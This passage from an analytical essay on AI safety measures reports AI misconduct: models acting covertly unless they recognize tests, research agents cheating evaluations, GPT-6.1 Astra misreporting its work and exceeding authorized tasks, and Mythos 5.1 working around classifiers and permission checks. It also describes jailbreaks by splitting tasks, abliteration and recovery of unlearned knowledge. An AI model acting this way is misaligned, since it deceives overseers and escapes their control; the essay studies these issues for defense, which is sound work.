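Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real ($p_u$ is 10%) and never when it recognizes a test ($p_t$ is zero). It scores 10% if it never recognizes a test and 1% if it recognizes nine tests out of ten. Training that only made the model better at spotting tests would therefore look like a tenfold improvement, even though the model would still act covertly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real.

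The same formula suggests that awareness doesn't fully explain the o3 result. If $p_t$ was zero and $p_u$ stayed the same, a fall from 13% to 0.4% would mean that the share of unrecognized tests had shrunk to about 3% of its earlier size. That would be a remarkable change, so it seems more likely that the training improved the model's conduct and that awareness made the improvement look larger. The size of each effect is uncertain because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

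o3 is an old model by now, and its figures say little about current ones. The difficulty of interpretation has remained, since a test can only measure conduct in the situations that the model takes it to present.

### Ten failures and an automated researcher

By August 2026, developers could search for such fixes automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods, test them on small open-weight models and build on those that scored well. The agents targeted ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

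For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each one:

$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that went from 40% honest answers to 82% would have achieved 0.70 of the possible improvement. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when the shares are uneven. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The best methods scored 82% for deception, 96% for reward hacking and 26% for sycophancy.

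The agents never saw the test questions, and the treated models also improved on all ten failures in a separate benchmark that the agents didn't know about. They improved in most of the audits too, in which another model tried to draw out the bad conduct in conversations of up to five turns. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is strong evidence that the treated models had learned something more general than how to pass particular benchmarks.

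All of these measures test behavior. Chen and colleagues required the hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the others, and they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms. But they distinguish mechanisms by the kind of situation, and did not check inside the models whether the cause of the lying had changed. A model that had learned to be honest in situations like these but was otherwise unchanged would score just as well. The fish recipes show that such a model is realistic. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

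Gaps in the measures matter more under heavy optimization. The agents tried about 150 methods for a typical failure, and selection kept those that did best on what the benchmarks covered. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that this kind of pressure leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

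In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. That was a sensible answer to the problem with the o3 result, and more alignment studies should do the same. However, this rule can't catch awareness that the measurement misses, and the model may have recognized many of the audits even before this training.

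### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, based on evidence about the model's behavior. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not publicly identify. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, citing a new set of alignment evaluations as evidence that it was better at staying within its authorized scope.

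OpenAI didn't need to know the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior to decide to hold the model back. As with jailbreaks, one failure on a behavioral test is stronger evidence than many passes, so these tests are better grounds for holding a model back than for clearing it.

Deciding whether to reuse the base model is harder. OpenAI intends to investigate what caused the regression, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* adds that the company hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model. Restarting from that model could avoid the tendency if it came from the later stages of training. But if the base model contributed to it, new post-training might leave it in place in situations the tests don't cover. OpenAI has not said which cause it suspects.

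The case also shows why a developer could not simply remove this disposition, and instead has to change when the model persists. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping short, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and staying within limits as difficult. The same persistence that helps the model fix a failing test in the user's program can lead it to exceed its authority by getting around an access restriction.

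### Signs inside the model

If good conduct in tests can't show that a tendency is gone, a developer could also look for signs of it in the model's activations. Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents from 2024. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, and supplied the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in another. They subtracted the activations for "no" from those for "yes" to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it before the model had written anything.

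The detector almost perfectly separated the prompts that would set off the hidden conduct from the others. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random dangerous prompt above a random safe one, was above 99%, though the researchers had used no examples of the trigger or the insecure code. This is an impressive result from two short texts, and if it held for naturally arising deception, it would solve much of the problem of unknown conditions.

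The researchers themselves gave reasons for doubt. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection with danger reached up to 98.7%. Many directions could detect the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts because it was so prominent in the middle layers. The researchers suspected that planting the backdoor might have made the difference so prominent, in which case a tendency that arose another way might be much harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also from 2024, claims that simple probes don't generalize to deception that nobody intended to train.

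The main objection is that a direction that accompanies the conduct may not cause it. A probe may respond to the trigger's wording, the subject of the prompt or the model's understanding of deception. A probe that responds to the model's understanding of deception would fire constantly on the fraud-screening model. In the image classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues studied, information that a network encoded but did not use was as easy to find as information it did use.

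*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection directly on Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models whose developers had built in harmless backdoors. One Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features active after a trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary text. They called a feature a detector if it reliably identified triggered prompts. They called a detector a cause if removing it stopped the switch of language or adding it to a clean prompt produced one.

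Many features detected the triggers very well but had almost no effect on the output, especially features of the attention and feed-forward outputs. Residual-stream features affected the output more often, but even there detection scores were a poor guide to causal effect. At one layer, the best detectors for the two triggers had the same F1 score, 0.946, where 1 means that a detector flags every triggered prompt and nothing else. Adding features to clean prompts produced French in up to 95% of cases but German in at most 7%. Removing the candidate features cut the switching rate by 38 percentage points for French and by only 2 for German. An auditor relying on the detection scores would have expected the same result for both languages. The models had seen little German in training, which may explain why it was hard to produce.

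Other work on the same models shows that a clean probe reading doesn't establish that a model is safe either. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that language probes still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, while the signal to switch to French traveled through a part of the activations that the probes didn't read. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the triggers worked largely through the same components the models use for ordinary French and German. If deception works similarly, a developer could not remove the tendency by deleting a separate part of the model, and deleting the shared components would damage the understanding of deception that an honest model needs.

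The objection limits what an internal sign can prove, but a tester can still use a sign that merely accompanies bad conduct to choose which prompts to examine more closely, which is valuable when nobody knows the trigger. To support a claim that a fix has removed the tendency, the developer has to meet the stronger standard Antoun and colleagues set, by showing that changing the sign changes the conduct and that a similar model without the tendency gives a different reading. These tests need at least one situation in which the model misbehaves. They are possible for a planted backdoor or a failure that has already appeared, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, but they can't yet clear a model whose bad conduct nobody has seen.

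## Whether suppression is enough when other safeguards stand behind it

Defense in depth means using several safeguards, so that harm requires all of them to fail. It is an argument for accepting a fix that only suppresses hazardous knowledge. No single safeguard is perfect, but several in sequence can leave a very small risk. The developer of a closed model can also monitor its use and repair any safeguard that fails. Suppression can therefore be adequate as one layer without withstanding every attack.

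No safeguard is perfect, including removal, since every data filter misses some documents. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust either. The rest of the argument depends on facts about the layers of safeguards, such as whether one mistake can disable several of them and how soon anyone would notice.

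### The layers around a hosted model

Someone who wants a hosted model's help with a weapon has to get past both its refusal training and separate classifiers that check the conversation. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's activations for all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide what to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. The classifiers fired consistently on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company treats Fable 5.1 as no more useful to a hacker than Opus 4.8.

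Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. It helps mainly by limiting how often someone can try. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance is only about 2%, unless the person opens another account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. Monitoring evidently catches some misuse, but these cases can't show how much goes undetected.

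Vetted access gives selected users weaker safeguards after the developer checks who they are and why they need them. Controls on physical materials work outside the AI company. For example, a firm that makes DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before filling the order. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences are not enough once new organisms become relatively easy to design.

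### RAND's layered strategy

The research organization RAND (2026) published a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, partly through safeguards for open-source models. One expands screening of products and customers for biological precursors. Two detect misuse by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and sharing warning signs among companies and governments. The other three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks.

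Different measures are meant for different attackers. Losing access to materials and information may stop a person working alone with few resources, but a state program can work around such barriers and may instead be discouraged by the risk of getting caught. Steph Guerra, who led the work, says in an interview with RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow down a sophisticated state program.

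This supports the idea that a safety fix doesn't have to stop everyone, but a developer can't rely on other safeguards that don't exist yet. RAND describes today's safeguards as fragmented across companies, governments and countries, and cautions that some of the nine measures will take years to put in place. Several would also lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone.

Defense in depth doesn't favor suppression over removal. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) includes information removal in its proposed layered defense, alongside classifiers and checks before DNA synthesis. Choosing suppression over removal is justified only if the other layers make removal unnecessary or removal's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

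### The arithmetic of shared failures

Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether layers fail separately. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attackers, and getting past one makes it no easier to get past the others. The share who get past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Three mediocre safeguards together do as well as one that stops 999 attackers out of 1,000. If real layers worked like this, suppression that missed 10% of attackers would be quite good enough.

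Now add a 2% chance of an event that defeats all three layers at once, such as the theft of the weights or a faulty setting that switches the safeguards off. The chance that an attacker gets through becomes

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

The total has risen from 0.1% to about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the shared event. A fourth layer that also missed 10% and failed in the same event would lower the total only to 2.0%.

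Suppose instead that the developer removes the knowledge, and that this stops half the attackers in the shared event:

$$0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011$$

The total falls to about 1.1%. Halving the chance of the shared event would have done just as much, so a developer who could do that more easily would not need removal. The removal also has to remain effective after the event. Unlearning with RMU would not, because a thief could reverse most of it with a little training on harmless data.

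Layers can also fail together without any shared event, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose 90% of attackers are novices who get past any given layer 5% of the time, and 10% are experts who get past it 55% of the time. Each layer misses 10% of attackers on average. But about 1.7% get past all three layers, which is 17 times the 0.1% you would get by multiplying the averages, and nearly all of them are experts.

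### How real layers have failed together

There seems to be no published estimate of how often real layers fail together, but there is a good example. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's Risk Report, reports that a flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with basic technical training, so blocking, logging and vetting were all missing or weak in the same place at the same time.

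Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

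We can't tell from this one case whether 2% is realistic. But it does show that something as ordinary as a wrong setting can cause a shared failure, and that a developer may rely on layers that aren't running. The absence of misuse reflects well on the people who had access, but it isn't evidence that the layers would have stopped anyone.

Neither refusals nor classifiers are likely to stop a request that is harmless by itself, a weakness that red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) has exposed. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms that tested Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get it to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The firm never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, the testers obtained parts of the work through separate requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those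 sessions ended in a working attack after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little.

A model without its safeguards might also weaken the controls on materials. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that would get past synthesis companies' screening and still assemble into dangerous viruses. The model met all five test criteria for one of ten viruses. It did well on the criteria for evading screening but was less consistent on those for biological function. Anthropic doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop the test. Still, the result is a reason not to treat DNA screening as fully independent of the model's safeguards.

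### Monitoring and repair

With a closed model, the developer can fix a safeguard for every user at once. After contractors at some of Anthropic's vendors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the company learned about it from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the route gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers.

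The delay that matters runs from the failure to the repair, and most of it can pass before anyone notices the failure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, until a week after the attack. OpenAI then added more monitoring of its agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents after its own incidents. These repairs support the claim that a developer can patch a closed system, but they also show that the monitoring had gaps until something went wrong.

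Automation has made it faster to find weaknesses before attackers do. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the people who had entered its bounty program for breaking the biological classifiers. The comparison covered 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounty program had run for weeks or months. A developer can use such a system to repair its classifiers sooner, but a well-funded attacker could presumably build one too. The comparison was with human entries, so it doesn't show what share of attacks the classifiers stop.

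Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at finishing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company calls weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Monitoring of internal use also caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, so such safeguards are not independent of the model's dispositions.

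### Who needs the knowledge

Suppression leaves the knowledge available for good uses. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information needed to make a bioweapon is also needed to make an antidote or a vaccine. In cybersecurity, the programmer who repairs a flaw and the criminal who exploits it both need to know how it works.

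Anthropic has some evidence of the benefit in biology. It gave five teams, each made up of a biologist and a language-model expert, 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imagined engineered fungus. Participants generally used an early version of Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards. Seven of the nine people who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. The exercise was small, and the ratings are the participants' opinions. A model that makes up for missing expertise could also help an attacker, so the exercise is evidence of the danger as well as the benefit.

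Anthropic's release of September 2026 tries to separate the two kinds of user. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and so the same residual knowledge, but different safeguards make their residual behavior very different. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote full working attacks in 245 of 250 trials on since-repaired flaws in an old version of Firefox. If a Fable 5.1 user asked for the same thing, the older Opus 4.8 would normally respond instead.

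OpenAI uses tiers for the same purpose. GPT-6 Astra is the first model it has rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers for approved defenders, Blue and Red. Under OpenAI's rules, Astra generally keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and refuses less for Red users. Only organizations can apply for Red. OpenAI considers factors including an applicant's identity and intended use. Approved users must still switch on the looser setting, and they may not pass their access on to customers.

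OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* argues that trusted defenders need these capabilities before attackers use AI at scale. But the restrictions on everyone else get in defenders' way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its own systems, closed models reportedly refused to help, so it turned to open-weight ones. Attackers can also switch to models that their developers can't monitor, so overly strict refusals can inconvenience defenders without stopping attackers.

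With tiered access, much of the risk depends on how well the developer vets users. A developer that removed the knowledge from its general model could still serve vetted users with a second model that has it, but would have to train and maintain both. GRAM's removable modules might reduce that work.

### What unlearning takes from ordinary users

Removal has another drawback if it also damages harmless knowledge. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, measured such damage in the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU. Ko's team wrote harmless questions around keywords from hazardous biology papers and dropped any that could be answered from the papers, which left 105. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless answer.

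No reply got a 1 before unlearning, but 45.7% did afterwards, and the average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5. The model's score on MMLU, the general exam, dropped only from 58.5% to 57.4%, so a developer who checked that exam alone would have missed nearly all the damage. The model could no longer coherently answer some questions, including how virology relates to other sciences, such as medicine.

Ko and colleagues also report a much higher figure, 98.7%. They trained a second model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, kept the ones with the worst replies, and measured how many of those replies scored 1. The figure shows that such questions exist, even on some subjects that seem unrelated to the forgotten material, but it does not estimate how often an ordinary user would ask one.

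The researchers also used three other unlearning methods to make a different model forget harmful material on subjects such as drugs and weapons, and these caused similar damage. Between 31.7% and 75.2% of replies to 161 related harmless questions got the lowest grade. To repair the damage, Ko and colleagues retrained one unlearned model on the questions it could no longer answer well. Its answers recovered, but the share of harmful replies on the forget set rose from zero to 10% with one training objective and 90% with another. The searches also kept finding new gaps.

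These were 7-billion-parameter models, and newer methods may do less damage. Data filtering may also do less, since O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent loss outside biology. But the unlearning methods that Ko and colleagues tested did a lot of damage, and it affected the students and researchers whose harmless questions are closest to the hazardous subject.

Classifiers also block harmless work. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block some requests it would prefer to allow, which it calls the safety margin. The company can later narrow the margin or lift the block for a vetted virologist, and the underlying model can still answer, whereas an RMU model would give the virologist the same gibberish it gives everyone else.

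### Testing layers separately and together

A developer can excuse any weak layer by pointing to the others, arguing that classifiers will catch the request if refusals fail, and monitoring will catch the user if the classifiers fail. Critics can fairly object that this credits each layer with protection it hasn't been shown to provide. A system that lets through 0.1% of attackers may have three layers that each miss 10%, or one excellent layer and two useless ones. Both get the same score in a test of the whole system, but the second has no working layer left if the excellent one fails.

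Anthropic's results show that one safeguard can hide a weakness in another. On plainly harmful single requests, with neither a system prompt nor the production classifiers, Fable 5.1 gave an unacceptable reply 5.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website, the rates were 0.47% and 0.46%. The model's own refusals had become less reliable, but the website results alone showed almost no change. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged the harm but included too much practical detail.

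Supporters of defense in depth can reply that the system's overall failure rate is what matters, because an attacker faces the whole system. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates gives the wrong overall rate whenever the layers share a weakness, but attacking the complete system takes that weakness into account. Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and found the trick of splitting a task into harmless-looking requests. Separate tests of the refusals and the classifiers might each have counted those requests as correctly allowed.

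The reply is right about what to measure, but current tests of whole systems are too small to confirm a very low failure rate. Gray Swan, another outside firm, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero successes in 100 tries is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. It would take about 3,000 tries without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, even if the test questions were a fair sample of what attackers ask.

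These tests also leave out some of the safeguards. A contracted tester's 6,500 requests don't show how soon Anthropic would have closed an ordinary customer's account. And as Guerra told The Irish Times, nobody can test biology from end to end, because that would mean having someone build a bioweapon.

Developers should do both kinds of test, and repeat the attacks on the whole system with each layer switched off in turn to measure how much protection that layer adds. A developer who relies on refusals when the classifiers fail should test the refusals with the classifiers off, using jailbreaks as well as plain requests. The 5.3% for Fable 5.1 comes from plain requests, so the model would probably fail to refuse a good deal more often if someone were trying to get past its refusals.

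## Whether stolen or released weights make removal necessary

Classifiers, account monitoring and vetted access all depend on the developer running the model. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run it without any of them, and the only protection left is whatever the developer built into the weights. This is the main argument for removing hazardous knowledge instead of suppressing it. It has four premises:

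1. People who want to do harm will get the weights, because a thief copies them or the developer publishes them.
2. Whoever holds the weights can discard the outside safeguards and undo suppression.
3. Removal survives this treatment.
4. The removed knowledge would have helped the attacker.

A rough formula shows how the premises depend on one another. Compared with suppression, removal lowers an attacker's chance of causing harm by about

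$$p\,(r_s - r_k)\,(h_1 - h_0)$$

Compared with suppressing a model's knowledge, removing it lowers an attacker's chance of success by the product of three factors: the chance that the attacker gets the weights, the share of attackers who could undo suppression minus the share who could undo removal, and the amount by which the knowledge raises the chance of success over the best alternative source. Suppose the developer publishes the weights, so the first factor is 1. If 90% of attackers could undo suppression but only 60% could undo removal, and the knowledge raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, removal lowers it by $1 \times 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.006$, or 0.6 percentage points. Removal adds almost nothing when any of the three factors is close to zero.

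### How attackers get the weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the premise about access is certain there. For a closed model, it depends on theft. The argument requires only that the chance of theft is high enough to plan for, even if none has happened yet. The case of the contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models shows that access controls can fail, but using a model through a key is different from copying its weights, so the case is weak evidence of how likely theft is.

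A stolen model is most valuable while no comparable model is free to download. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a thief has a 2% chance each year of copying a certain model, the chance over five years is almost 10%, but after about a year the thief would gain little that a free download could not provide. A one-year lead could still matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where the newest closed models are getting good at exploiting the flaws they find, but it would matter less to someone who wants textbook virology.

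Removal is also less useful against the people most likely to steal the weights. Breaking into a leading AI company probably takes a state or a well-funded group, which would also have the staff and data to teach the model the knowledge its developer removed. Removal would help more if the thief then leaked the weights to people with fewer resources.

### What a holder of the weights can undo

The premise about suppression has the strongest evidence. RAND recently tested several open-weight models, and Guerra describes removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, tested 21 popular open-weight models and could modify all of them to bypass their safeguards.

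Journalists have also removed the safeguards from a released model. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, describes tests with Alice, an AI safety group. The Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. The tool automates abliteration, a weight edit that suppresses refusals, and is similar to the tool Kuo and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

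Most people who want an altered model can download one without using the tool. Its creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. WXXI News reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The two model counts probably overlap, and the download count comes from the toolmaker. It also includes repeat downloads by the same person, so it shows that the models are easy to get but doesn't measure how many people use them.

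Some altered models are in use. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story, describes 293 days of research by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. They examined thousands of open models on computers that anyone could reach over the internet, and found hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the safeguards. They could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. Models on private machines would not appear in such a survey. Evidence about what people do with them is mostly anecdotal, and includes legitimate uses such as security research.

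The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that abliteration is uncertain to work on the largest models and often degrades them. That may protect these models against the quickest methods, but OpenAI's researchers found a slower one that brought refusals close to zero while keeping general ability intact. *Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference in dangerous capability between the intact model and the model without its safeguards, which it calls the "safety gap". When a fix only suppresses knowledge, a developer who publishes the weights should assume that attackers can recover most of the capability it hides.

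### What it costs to undo each fix

Whether removal survives depends on what the attacker is prepared to spend. The known costs look like this:

| Fix | Successful attack | Hazardous material needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside classifiers and monitoring | Run the model without them | No |
| Refusal training | Automated weight edit, under ten minutes | No |
| Unlearning with RMU or NPO | Ten harmless examples for most of the lost accuracy, 1,000 for all of it | No |
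| Selective gradient masking, 254 million parameters | 350 steps with 92 million biology tokens | Yes |
| Data filtering, language model with 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps with 305 million tokens, about $50 | Yes |
| Data filtering, protein model with 3 billion parameters | 12 to 20 H100 hours, $47 to $79 | Yes |

The rows come from different models and tests, so only large differences between them are informative. The $50 attack also may not have achieved a full recovery. Anyone who can afford a used laptop could afford any of the attacks in the table.

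The premise is therefore false if "survives" means that an attacker can't reverse the removal. But removal does survive attackers who lack the hazardous material or can't train a model on it. Most people who download an altered model out of curiosity or anger are probably in this group, but a competent research team is not.

### What the attacker could learn elsewhere

Much of the material that a developer might remove is public. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that biology data is "freely out there and open" because it is meant for discovery and saving lives. Drug and biotechnology companies already restrict much of their own data, so the greater concern is open data and tools from universities and research institutes. She proposes tiers of access for the datasets most easily misused. Axios cautions that restricting public material could slow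 science.

Guerra also calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more alarmed, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The two positions are compatible, because a model could guide someone competently through a step that isn't the hardest one. The trials of novices don't settle the matter, since language models helped them a lot with computer-based tasks but not clearly in the laboratory.

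The value of the knowledge also depends on the attacker. A trained virologist can read the papers, so the model's knowledge adds little for her, and she could probably restore it anyway. A novice who struggles to understand the papers would gain more from a model that explains them, but is less able to restore what the developer removed. Removal should therefore hinder novices most, although the practical difficulties of laboratory work are also most likely to stop them.

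Removing knowledge from one model does almost nothing to stop an attacker who can download an equally capable open-weight model that still has it. Removal works much better when every leading developer does it, but testing a single model can't show whether developers have coordinated.

An altered model can supply encouragement as well as information. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research center, told WXXI News that he worries more about how these models egg users on, for example by praising a plan to build a bomb. A developer could filter out every paper on explosives and still have a model that encourages a lonely and angry person, because removing facts would not change that disposition.

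Even if all four premises held, removal would be necessary only if no other measure would suffice. A developer can decline to publish the weights. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company doesn't release versions it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Some safeguards, such as DNA screening, still work after weights are stolen or released, because someone with a private copy of a model still has to buy materials, even though nobody can monitor their conversations with it. RAND adds that detection systems should look for activities that seem harmless separately but suspicious together.

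### Cost of recovery as a standard

The argument from escaped weights tends to treat removal as all or nothing, but the costs in the table form a scale. A better standard is the cost of recovery, the data, compute and skill that an attacker needs to bring a capability back. Call the attacker's budget of these three things $b$. The share of the capability that the attacker can regain is

$$G(b) = \max_{a:\ \mathrm{cost}(a)\,\le\, b}\ \frac{C(M_a) - C(M)}{C(M_0) - C(M)}$$

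$C$ is the score on a test of the hazardous capability. $M$ is the fixed model, $M_a$ is the same model after attack $a$, and $M_0$ is the model as it would have been without the fix. $G$ is 0 if the attacker regains none of the capability and 1 if he regains all of it. $G$ never falls as the attacker's budget grows.

Suppose an unlearned model and a filtered one both score 30% on such a test, and the model without a fix scores 70%. An attacker with $20 and only harmless text raises the unlearned model to 66%, so $G$ is $36/40$, or 0.9, while the filtered model stays at 30%. An attacker with $100 and a collection of hazardous papers raises both models to 66%. The filter therefore gives strong protection, but only against attackers who don't have the papers.

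The curve covers both older standards. Residual behavior is the score the attacker reaches at his budget. Residual knowledge shows up as how far the fixed model's curve rises above the curve of a control model that never learned the subject. If it doesn't rise above the control's, any leftover knowledge gives the attacker no advantage that the test can detect.

A developer who reports how hard it is to recover a capability should first describe the attacker's access, equipment, expertise and data. It matters especially whether the data is harmless, related to the subject, or the material the fix targeted. The report should also cover the kinds of attack the testers tried and how many settings they searched for each. It should say how good the model still was at other things afterwards, because an attack that restores knowledge of virology but leaves the model unable to write coherently hasn't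 really succeeded.

It should also define exactly what counts as recovery. Maiwald and colleagues count a filtered protein model as recovered when it matches the unfiltered one. They checked only every 500 steps, so they give a range for each cost. The cost also depends on which viruses are used in the test. For the 650-million-parameter model, recovery was slowest on a group made up of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, where it cost about $15 at their prices. Recovery on the viruses they class as pathogens of concern cost $4 to $6. The model had already recovered on influenza A by the first check, at a cost of no more than about $2. The highest figure alone would therefore overstate the protection against the viruses that matter most.

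Any published figure for the resources an attack needs is also an upper bound, because someone may find an attack that needs fewer. Maiwald and colleagues tested only fine-tuning all the weights on the missing data, and they say that editing weights directly or putting information in the prompt could plausibly take fewer resources.

### Blocking what a model could learn later

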